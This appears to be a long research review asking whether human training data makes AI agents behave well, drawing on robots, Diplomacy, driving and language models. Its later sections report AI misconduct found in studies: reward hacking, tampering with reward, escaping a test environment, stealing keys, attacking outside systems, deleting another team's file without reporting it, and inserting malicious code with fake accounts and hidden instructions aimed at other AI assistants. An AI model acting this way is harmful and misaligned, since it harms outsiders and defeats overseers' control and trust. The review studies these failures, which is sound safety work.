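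The evidence on parenting is weaker here than it looks, because it concerns differences between people and not what they have in common. If everyone in a country speaks Japanese, upbringing explains no differences in their language, yet they all learned it from others. Similarly, two neighbours may differ in kindness mostly because of their genes, while both owe their belief that slavery is wrong to the society they grew up in. Psychologists still disagree about whether people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for social rules or build them in childhood from more general abilities. Instincts alone don't seem to be enough to make people treat others well. *Alignment is social* (2025) describes getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others as the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies.

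Raising a child with no human contact would be a more direct test, but it would be monstrous and wouldn't give a clear answer. Byrnes agrees that such isolation can produce unkind adults. But the child would lack affection, conversation and anyone to be kind to, as well as examples to copy, so we couldn't tell which lack caused the unkindness.

Culture can explain how values spread and how later generations improve on them, but not where the first values came from or why children find some people worth copying. Each person depends heavily on human examples, but the species had none to begin with. An AI trained from random parameters without human data would have no human culture to absorb, and it would have no social instincts unless its designers wrote some into its reward or its environment favoured something similar.

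### Helping, caring, and caring about people

Waibel and colleagues measured helpful behaviour by counting shared food items. Whether such behaviour shows concern for others depends on what causes it. An agent that cares about another represents how the other is doing and acts to improve it, so it will look for a new way to help if the usual one stops working. The foraging robots can't have cared in this sense, because none of their sensors registered how much food the others had, and so a robot shared no more when its groupmates had gone without.

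André and Nolfi's clone-raised robots come closer to showing concern for others, since they left their food to help a partner in trouble. But stuck partners were blue, so a robot that simply drove up to anything blue and waited there would have done just as well. One could test for this by turning a free partner blue, or by marking stuck partners with a different colour and seeing whether the robots still helped them. The robots would almost certainly fail the second test, because their network is so small and cannot learn during its lifetime.

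Waibel's robots looked identical and could not remember past meetings, so they could not favour their clones. A robot from a generous population would presumably share just as readily with strangers, which is mildly encouraging. Hamilton's rule explains why the generosity spread, but it doesn't limit who benefits from it afterwards, and people also sympathise with others far beyond their families. But such generosity may not last. When André and Nolfi put their always-helpful robots among unrelated partners, selection quickly reduced the helping.

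An agent can care about others without counting people among them, which Byrnes calls the problem of the moral circle. He thinks people have innate ways of detecting their own kind, through faces, ways of walking, the sound of speech and soft touch. These reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people differ on cases in between, such as whether to care about the feelings of flies. An AI with human-like sympathy might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

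None of the evolved robots encountered people, so the experiments are not evidence about whether agents that care about one another would also care about humans. Humans care about other humans, but evolution shaped them to live together. The closest equivalent for AI would be a population of agents that evolved to care about one another, and they would have no particular reason to care about humans.

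## The same task learned with and without human data

The evolved robots had no counterparts that learned the same task from human examples. Researchers have made that comparison, with varying strictness, in Go, the board game Diplomacy and simulated driving. Leaving out human data did no visible harm in Go but caused problems in Diplomacy and driving, where an agent's success depends on what the people around it do.

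### Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero became much stronger than AlphaGo without the human games that AlphaGo had started from. DeepMind also redesigned the network and the search, so we can't credit the whole improvement to removing the human games.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why self-play is enough in games like this. Go has two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, sound self-play methods approach the strategy π with the best guaranteed result,

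v = max_π min_σ J(π, σ)

where J(π, σ) is the average result of playing π against an opponent's strategy σ. A player who uses this strategy can expect at least v against anyone, and in a balanced game that means not losing on average. If the opponent has strange habits, the result can only stay the same or improve. An agent that wants to win at Go can therefore ignore how people play it.

Even so, AlphaZero's chess overlaps with human chess in more than its openings. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, from 2021, looked for human concepts inside the network. Suppose that c(s) is the value of a concept in position s, such as a score for how safe the king is, and that h(s) is the list of numbers the network computes internally for that position. In the simplest version of this method, researchers look for weights w that make

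w · h(s) ≈ c(s)

If the same weights also work on new positions, the concept can be read from the network's internal numbers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that many human concepts passed this kind of test, and that they became readable at about the stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was growing fastest.

The test shows only that the program contains the information, which it may not use as a person would. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack. Four of the world's top grandmasters were asked to study examples of these new concepts. As with the openings, the overlap with human concepts probably comes from the game itself, because any player has to notice many of the same threats to win.

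### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each starts with three or four centres and as many military units, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. On every turn, all the players choose orders for their units at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Only one player can win, but it is very hard to make progress without temporary allies. In the "no-press" version that researchers use, players can't talk, so they have to show what they want through their orders.

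If the game ends without a winner, a player with C_i centres receives

C_i² / Σ C_j²

where the sum covers all the players. Someone with 10 centres, facing three survivors with 8 each, would get 100/292, or 34 per cent. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or 14.3 per cent.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook presented DORA, the first agent to learn seven-player Diplomacy without human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, far too many to check. DORA's network therefore proposes a short list for each player, and a search looks for probabilities of playing each option such that no player would gain by changing only their own. To find good moves that the network has missed, the program also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. The network then learns from the search results.

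The method works extremely well with two players. In a version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria, DORA averaged 78 per cent against five leading human players, including the one who ranked first. With seven players the results were very different. The researchers put one agent in a game with six copies of another, often SearchBot, a strong earlier agent built on human games:

| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's score |
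|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when playing alone against six copies of the other. A simple difference in skill doesn't explain this, because the better player should have scored more than 14.3 per cent, an equal share among seven players.

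The rules of Diplomacy suggest a reason, since a supporting order works only if it exactly matches the order it supports. Suppose two allies can attack from the north or the south, and the attack succeeds only if both choose the same side. If a share q of the other players choose north, choosing north succeeds with probability q and choosing south with probability 1 − q. Learning therefore pushes everyone towards north if q starts above one half, and towards south if it starts below. Each outcome is a convention, one of several ways to coordinate that succeeds only if others follow it too.

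A small chance event early in training can decide which convention a group adopts. With ten such choices, each equally likely to go either way, two separate groups would agree on all ten once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times.

This explains the scores between the two runs of DORA, which used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. DORA scored lower among copies from its other run than among SearchBots. Those copies may also have been stronger opponents, so the scores don't measure exactly how different the conventions were. But neither run used human data, so the lack of it can't explain why their agents fail to cooperate with each other. DORA's conventions look more arbitrary than inhuman, and people's conventions would look equally arbitrary to a newcomer.

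### Keeping an agent near human play

Human games can determine which conventions an agent learns. Bakhtin and colleagues also started self-play from networks trained on human games, and kept using the human-trained network to propose moves during training. One copy of this agent scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 0.5 per cent against six copies of the agent. Against six DORAs, the agent scored only 3.2 per cent.

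The benefit faded as further self-play made the agent a worse match for humanlike players. The agent's score among SearchBots was 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates, 34.3 per cent after 100,000 and 28.4 per cent after 300,000. When the researchers let self-play change the proposed moves too, the score was 18.6 per cent after 300,000 updates.

Diplodocus, which many of the same researchers presented in 2022, keeps the human influence in place throughout training. It uses the same kind of penalty as reward-trained language models, with a human anchor τ fitted to human games. Each player i in the agent's search maximises

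u_i(π) − λ KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

where u_i is the expected score, λ is the price of departing from the anchor, and

KL(π_i ‖ τ_i) = Σ π_i(a) log[π_i(a) / τ_i(a)]

Once the search settles, it chooses an action a with a probability roughly proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the action's estimated score, from 0 to 1.

Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B would raise the player's score by one percentage point, or 0.01. With λ at 0.1, the odds of B rise by a factor of e^0.1, so the agent chooses it 11 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.001, they rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the agent almost always chooses B. The smaller λ is, the more readily the agent departs from humanlike play to take a slight advantage.

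During a match, Diplodocus's search treats each player's λ as uncertain, usually between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, the agent chooses its own move with λ at 0.0001. With λ that low, it would choose a move that people make once in a thousand turns if the move raised its score by a tenth of a percentage point (0.001), because the penalty for such a rare move is log 1,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.0007. The anchor therefore barely restrains the agent's own choices, and human data helps mainly in predicting what the other players will do.

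The 2022 team tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one AI and six people, who didn't know which player was the AI. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent, while DORA averaged 13. With a standard error of three points, DORA's result is compatible with an equal share of one seventh, or about 14 per cent, so an agent that has never seen a human game can do about as well as the average player in a mixed group of people. But DORA was much weaker here than in the two-player game, where its play was superhuman.

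Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent was which. One said that DORA attacked too many players at once and didn't consider that this would turn them against it. Another said that it didn't account for how often people retaliate out of spite, even when retaliating isn't their best move. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version, and one called the other version's cooperation poor.

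The timing of human data also matters. Against a varied set of AI opponents, DORA scored 13 per cent, an agent that only started from human play scored 15, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29. Diplodocus also uses a different search, so the anchor may not account for the whole gap. Bakhtin and colleagues also measured how well the agents' policies predicted the moves in human games. As training continued, the policies without an anchor became less accurate, including the one that had started from human play. The more strongly anchored version of Diplodocus stayed accurate while its score rose.

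This is closer to the coupling in language models than a comparison at a single level of skill, because it follows agents as they improve. Their resemblance to people faded unless they had an anchor. But the resemblance was in their moves on a board, which can be humanlike without being kind.

Agents have the same problem fitting in with people in a game based on Overcooked, in which players share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The pattern was weaker with real people. Coordination can also improve without human data. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that practising with varied self-play partners in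 varied kitchens improved coordination with people, in a study with 73 participants. An agent whose partners have different habits can't rely on one convention, so it has to learn to adapt.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving also depends on conventions, and researchers have varied the amount of human data used to train simulated drivers while holding almost everything else fixed. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained drivers on real road layouts. Each driver received +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with no reward for keeping its distance or giving way. Each practised for the equivalent of about 63 years. Some learned by self-play alone, while others also had an anchor fitted to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving.

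The anchored agents minimised

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ E[KL(τ ‖ π_θ)]

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, τ is the human anchor, π_θ is the driver's policy and λ is 0.075. The expectation E covers the situations that the driver itself gets into, which may not appear in the human data.

The two policies are in the opposite order from the Diplodocus formula, which changes what the penalty discourages. Suppose that at some junction the anchor slows down half the time and the driver only 1 per cent of the time. The divergence is 1.61 in this order but would be 0.64 in the Diplomacy order. The driving penalty is especially severe when an agent stops doing something people often do, while the Diplomacy penalty is especially severe when an agent does something people almost never do.

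To test the drivers, Cornelisse and colleagues put each one into recorded human traffic. They counted a collision as "at-fault" if the tested driver had caused it. The last column gives the average share of the route that the driver completed:

| Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 100.0% |
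| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 99.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 100.0% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 99.9% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. Ten minutes wasn't enough, because total collisions rose even though at-fault collisions fell. The task, the reward and the amount of practice were the same, so the anchor to human driving is the obvious cause.

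However, the anchored drivers left the road about twice as often. The share of drivers that reached their destination without colliding or leaving the road was 96.7 per cent with no human data and 96.8 per cent with 30 minutes of it. The human data made almost no difference to how often drivers failed, but it made their failures less dangerous to others. In 10,000 test scenes, the unanchored driver caused 213 collisions, about 50 of which (23.3 per cent) involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour. The anchored driver caused 62, and only about one was that severe.

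Systems trained only on human examples did worse. SMART, which learned by imitation, had an at-fault rate of 12.5 per cent with the same 30 minutes of data and 1.6 per cent with 52 days of it. The anchor fitted to 30 minutes of data succeeded in only 37 per cent of scenes by itself. Most of the skill therefore came from self-play. Human data made the agent use that skill to drive in a particular way, so its effect depended on what else the agent had learned from.

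Part of what it corrected was haste. The unanchored drivers took 38 steps of a tenth of a second on average to finish, compared with 64 for the anchored ones, and they cut in and squeezed through narrow gaps. The reward helps explain this. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68, and arriving after 64 is worth 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53. Suppose that a crash costs 1 point at once and ends the journey, and that only the fast driver risks one, with probability p. Hurrying then pays if

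0.68(1 − p) − p > 0.53

which holds for p up to about 9 per cent. A driver that followed this reward perfectly would accept a one-in-eleven chance of crashing to save 2.6 seconds. No person would choose that trade, but nothing in the reward ruled it out. Human data was therefore compensating for a misstated reward as well as teaching conventions.

The test favours humanlike drivers. Recorded cars follow their original paths whatever the tested driver does, so they can't brake for it. A driver that exactly retraced the original human's path would never hit a moving car, because the human hadn't. A bold driver that relied on others to react, as its copies did in training, would crash more often here than in real traffic. The group trained without human data also used some human data, since its starting positions and destinations came from recorded journeys. These points make the size of the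 effect uncertain, but they don't explain why the unanchored drivers rushed.

### Writing the conventions into the reward

Engineers can also describe good driving in the reward instead of showing examples of it. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained AI drivers in the GIGAFLOW simulator. The drivers covered 1.6 billion kilometres without seeing any human driving. They learned to take turns when lanes merged and to turn around when an accident blocked the road. The trained policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. With its settings chosen for safety, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

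Human examples are therefore not necessary for driving that looks natural. But the reward covered far more than arriving safely. It encouraged drivers to stay in the centre of their lane and face the right way, and it penalised running red lights and stop signs, braking too hard and accelerating too fast. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms. In either case, people decided which parts of human driving mattered and wrote them into the reward, so they influenced how the system drove without giving it human examples.

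GIGAFLOW also shows that skill and caution can vary separately. The researchers randomised the weight of each part of the reward for each driver and gave those weights to the network as an input. A single network learned to drive cautiously, run red lights or occasionally go against the traffic, depending on these reward weights. Lowering one of these weights could make the trained policy more likely to run a red light, without retraining.

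A written reward does not cover every case. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised drivers for crossing it. Some drivers avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and going around the line. This specification gaming explained only about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others happened because the test counted violations differently from the training simulator.

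The drivers also ignored stop signs. The researchers had deliberately left out a penalty for this because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. In 62 per cent of 117 violations, the driver didn't need to give way to anyone, but 14 per cent created danger.

Sisask and colleagues then built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, whereas the human rule is that the car on the side road does. Hiding the stop lines from the drivers changed who gave way in only one scene. The drivers had learned to avoid each other without learning the human rule for who goes first.

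They stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at a crossing, although they were not rewarded for courtesy. When a pedestrian was already crossing, they let the person go first 85 per cent of the time, usually by passing behind them, and drove across in front the other 15 per cent.

Human examples might have closed some of these gaps, since few people drive around a red light through oncoming traffic. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding human data for behaviour that is hard to specify, because they haven't found a general method for computing whether a driver has given way. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as an anchor for a related reason. It describes departures from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads.

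### From conduct to values

An agent can follow conventions and act cautiously while pursuing almost any final goal. A burglar, for example, can drive on the correct side of the road and wait at crossings. The anchored drivers also kept their original reward for reaching a destination without crashing. The anchor added a penalty for not driving like a person, but neither the reward nor the penalty measured other people's welfare. If these drivers had goals at all, the experiments don't show that human data changed those goals.

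Yet much of ordinary decency consists of conventions, such as taking turns and keeping appointments, that depend on what other people expect. However capable an agent is, it needs some information about people to learn which conventions they have adopted, just as it does to learn which side of the road they drive on. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, because self-play agents that were free to invent their own would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

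An agent could also get that information without imitation, by reading a traffic code or watching people, and a selfish agent would have good reason to do either. Diplodocus used what it had learned about human play largely to predict people, then chose the moves that benefited it most. An agent like that becomes easier to live with as it learns more about the people around it, but it could also use that knowledge to exploit them. These experiments therefore support the claim that human data helps an agent fit in with people, but they don't show that it gives the agent any reason to care about them.

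Caution is slightly different, because the rushing drivers had exploited a flaw in their reward, and human examples corrected it without anyone having to describe it. This seems more relevant to morality, since people can't write down everything they want an AI to avoid. But the correction covers only what people do in situations like those in the data. Even with an anchor, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent in 200 especially difficult scenes.

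Imitation can also copy a habit without its purpose. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained AI drivers to imitate people in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and then tested them in a simulation of Boston, where it keeps right. In one scene, an AI driver kept left, which put it in the oncoming lane, and hit another car head-on. The driver had learned to keep left, but not that people in Singapore do so to avoid hitting one another.

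The researchers then had the drivers practise on a map of Boston by self-play, still anchored to the policy from Singapore. The drivers were rewarded for arriving and penalised for colliding or leaving the road. In the same scene, the cars now kept to the right and all reached their destinations. Across the Boston tests, the failure rate fell from 63.3 to 13.6 per cent without any examples of driving in Boston. Practising with the reward and the map had corrected a convention the drivers learned from human data in Singapore.

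The same study trained other drivers in Singapore by self-play alone. These drivers reached their destinations almost every time, but they drove less realistically than the anchored ones. Human data made the driving more realistic, while the penalty for crashing gave the drivers a reason to avoid collisions.

Driving is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from text, because a driving record contains only what people did on the road, while human writing also includes their reasons, such as why someone kept a promise that required sacrifice or regretted breaking one. A language model can therefore learn to predict when people will set a convention aside because following it would hurt someone, which a car can't learn from records of other cars' movements.

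## Language models trained further by reward

After a language model has learned from human writing, developers train it further by reward, and this training may reward something other than good behaviour. If human data is enough to make a model behave well, the model should still behave well after the further training.

### What "zero data" leaves out

Two systems from 2025 start from networks pretrained on human text, so neither counts as AI trained without human data, even though both have "zero" in their names, as AlphaZero does.

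The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). "Zero" here means that the developers skipped the usual step of showing the model worked solutions before reward training. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model writes 16 answers, each consisting of some reasoning and a final result. A program checks the result and gives a reward r for being correct and for using the required format. It then compares the 16 answers with one another:

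A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn nothing. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the comparison gives the program nothing to reinforce.

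The method can therefore only strengthen answers that the model already produces now and then. Pretraining on human text made the first successes possible. The whole run generated about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps, with 32 questions at each step), whereas in Byrnes's made-up example, a network with random parameters would need around 10⁵⁰ attempts to produce a correct proof.

The model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives. At one point it started writing "wait" much more often, and one solution included the phrase "aha moment". It also mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, and its writing was often hard to read. The reward didn't depend on readability, so it didn't discourage this.

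DeepSeek included a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, but with a weight of only 0.001. An answer to which that version gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would be penalized by about 230 × 0.001 = 0.23, much less than the one point for a correct answer. DeepSeek also replaced the earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty soon stopped comparing the model with one trained only on human data. The model probably stayed close to human language mainly because it started there and learned only from its own answers. Byrnes said he would be confused if a model's reasoning stopped resembling any language and the model remained decent, but a mixture of English and Chinese is still far from that.

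The company made the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, by adding thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also removed the human-written problems. One model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a programming puzzle, and a Python interpreter runs the code to establish the right answer. As solver, it may have to predict a program's output, for instance, or find an input that would produce a given output. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

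1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

so a puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while an impossible one earns nothing. This pushes the proposer towards puzzles that are hard but within reach.

The loop resembles AlphaZero's self-play, but it started with pretrained Qwen and Llama models, and their pretraining affected how much they improved. A Qwen model specialised in code began 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". The reward covered only puzzles and formatting, so it did not directly reward hostile reasoning. We can't tell from occasional examples whether this reasoning came from reward training or from text the model had been trained on.

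### Cheating after reward training

Reward training can teach language models to exploit faulty rewards, as agents trained from scratch do. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) designed a task with a proxy reward for passing tests and a true reward for getting the mathematics right, so they could count exactly how often a model cheated. They first trained models on worked solutions produced by another model. When as little as 1 per cent of these solutions contained cheating, the models learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

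Çağatan and Zhao found that a language model gamed a simplified boat race and that reinforcement learning didn't correct such failures. We would expect this when the reward itself is wrong.

Gray Swan's cheating test covers 20 models, all trained on human text. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

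Human text alone therefore doesn't keep cheating rare. We can't tell from the range what does, because the developers also differ in their reward checks, safety training and the texts they use. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly concluded from its own tests that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating, and that raw capability is not the only influence.

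The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's cheating rates for three successive OpenAI models in cybersecurity exercises: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each rate is based on 475 runs and has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the rates show no clear trend. AISI treats them as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

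### From cheating to attacks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that discovered how to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave more seriously in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more broadly. The team prepared models through either the prompt or further training on synthetic documents, then trained them by reward on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that allowed cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes this design and attempts to reproduce it outside the company.

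A larger Anthropic experiment followed in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 real training environments they knew were hackable. They wanted to approximate what ordinary training might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

They then tested the model, which they called Hacker-Opus, in simulations based on real security incidents. It broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and keys, and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it found notes from a previous agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to the AI company Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked Hugging Face anyway, after confirming that the site appeared real. It also tampered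 with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Pretraining was the same for both versions, so the human text in it can't explain the difference. Skill could partly explain it, since training on many tasks may also make a model better at breaking into computers. Training a second copy for just as long in environments with reliable checks would separate the effect of skill from that of reward hacking. But skill doesn't explain why a model would give dangerous advice to get a better score from a grader, and Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to the recent incidents.

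Hacker-Opus nevertheless appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a rewarding way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. They warn that ordinary tests of behaviour would barely reveal the problem. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning did show a strong desire for a high score. OpenAI notes that partly trained versions of several leading models also reason about what their grader will reward, without special prompting.

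### Judging an attack wrong and making it

One of the incidents behind these simulations took place at AISI in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real, unrelated software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and left hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

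Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. In long tasks, a program periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

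After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued the task instead of answering, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models compared often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would hurt real people.

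These models therefore had knowledge from human writing, and it was often correct, but it didn't control what they did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also found that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and gave them more often than less capable Anthropic models did. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the bad reasons favoured continuing. The researchers suspect that training rewarded completing tasks too heavily, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

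They also built 100 other simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

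Among OpenAI's models, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, attacks became more common as capability increased. This is the opposite of the capability–values coupling, even though these models were trained on large amounts of human data. The increase may be partly because a more skilled model with the same inclinations would go further, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly said they stopped because of practical obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it said that the responses to its actions were fabricated.

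Anthropic's later models seem to have reversed the trend, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the later models became better behaved or only better at recognising tests.

### Changing what the model reads

In all these comparisons, the human data stays roughly the same while other things change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead varied only the text about AI when they pretrained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per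 cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly (for the third) or well (for the fourth) in high-stakes situations.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned but useful for a goal such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios came from articles about AI safety and matched the synthetic documents. Others came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

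| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, articles | Misaligned choices, textbook | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 0.49 |
| mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 0.48 |
| bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% | – |
| good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 0.45 |

The last column is the average score on seven standard tests, which Tice and colleagues ran after training the models further on example conversations and preferences. Removing the text about AI lowered this average by one point and misaligned choices by 14 points. Adding good examples lowered the average by four points and misaligned choices by 36. The better-behaved models were slightly less capable, so greater capability can't explain their better choices.

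This comes close to meeting Mill's condition, since the models shared a design and almost all of their training text. After the further training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training text included documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding similar documents only in about the last 1 per cent of the base model's training worked nearly as well as including them throughout.

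The direction of the effect suggests that human data is not always good for a model. Ordinary human writing about AI, with its rebellious computers and warnings about deception, led these models to make worse choices. The helpful documents were written largely by other language models, and they count as human data only indirectly, because those models had learned from human text.

The tests were also simple. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, and the 45 per cent rate after training on ordinary text isn't far below that. The extra documents may partly have taught the models to recognise which option a good AI would take. All four models were the same size, so the experiment shows that text affects values at one level of capability, but not that it makes values improve as capability grows.

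In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) compared models of several sizes. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher chooses one of five ships for a trading run. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then trained on example decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the large model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92 per cent of the time if it had read about profit.

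In another test, the researchers left two of the charter's seven rules out of the example decisions, so the models could learn them only from the documents. Reading the documents raised compliance with those rules from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller model with 27 billion parameters. In a model with 4 billion parameters, no amount of reading the researchers tried affected behaviour. These models come from different families and had different amounts of reading, so size may not be the only cause. But if larger models do learn more of their behaviour from what they read, human data and capability would jointly produce the coupling. Larger models would presumably also learn more from documents about maximising profit.

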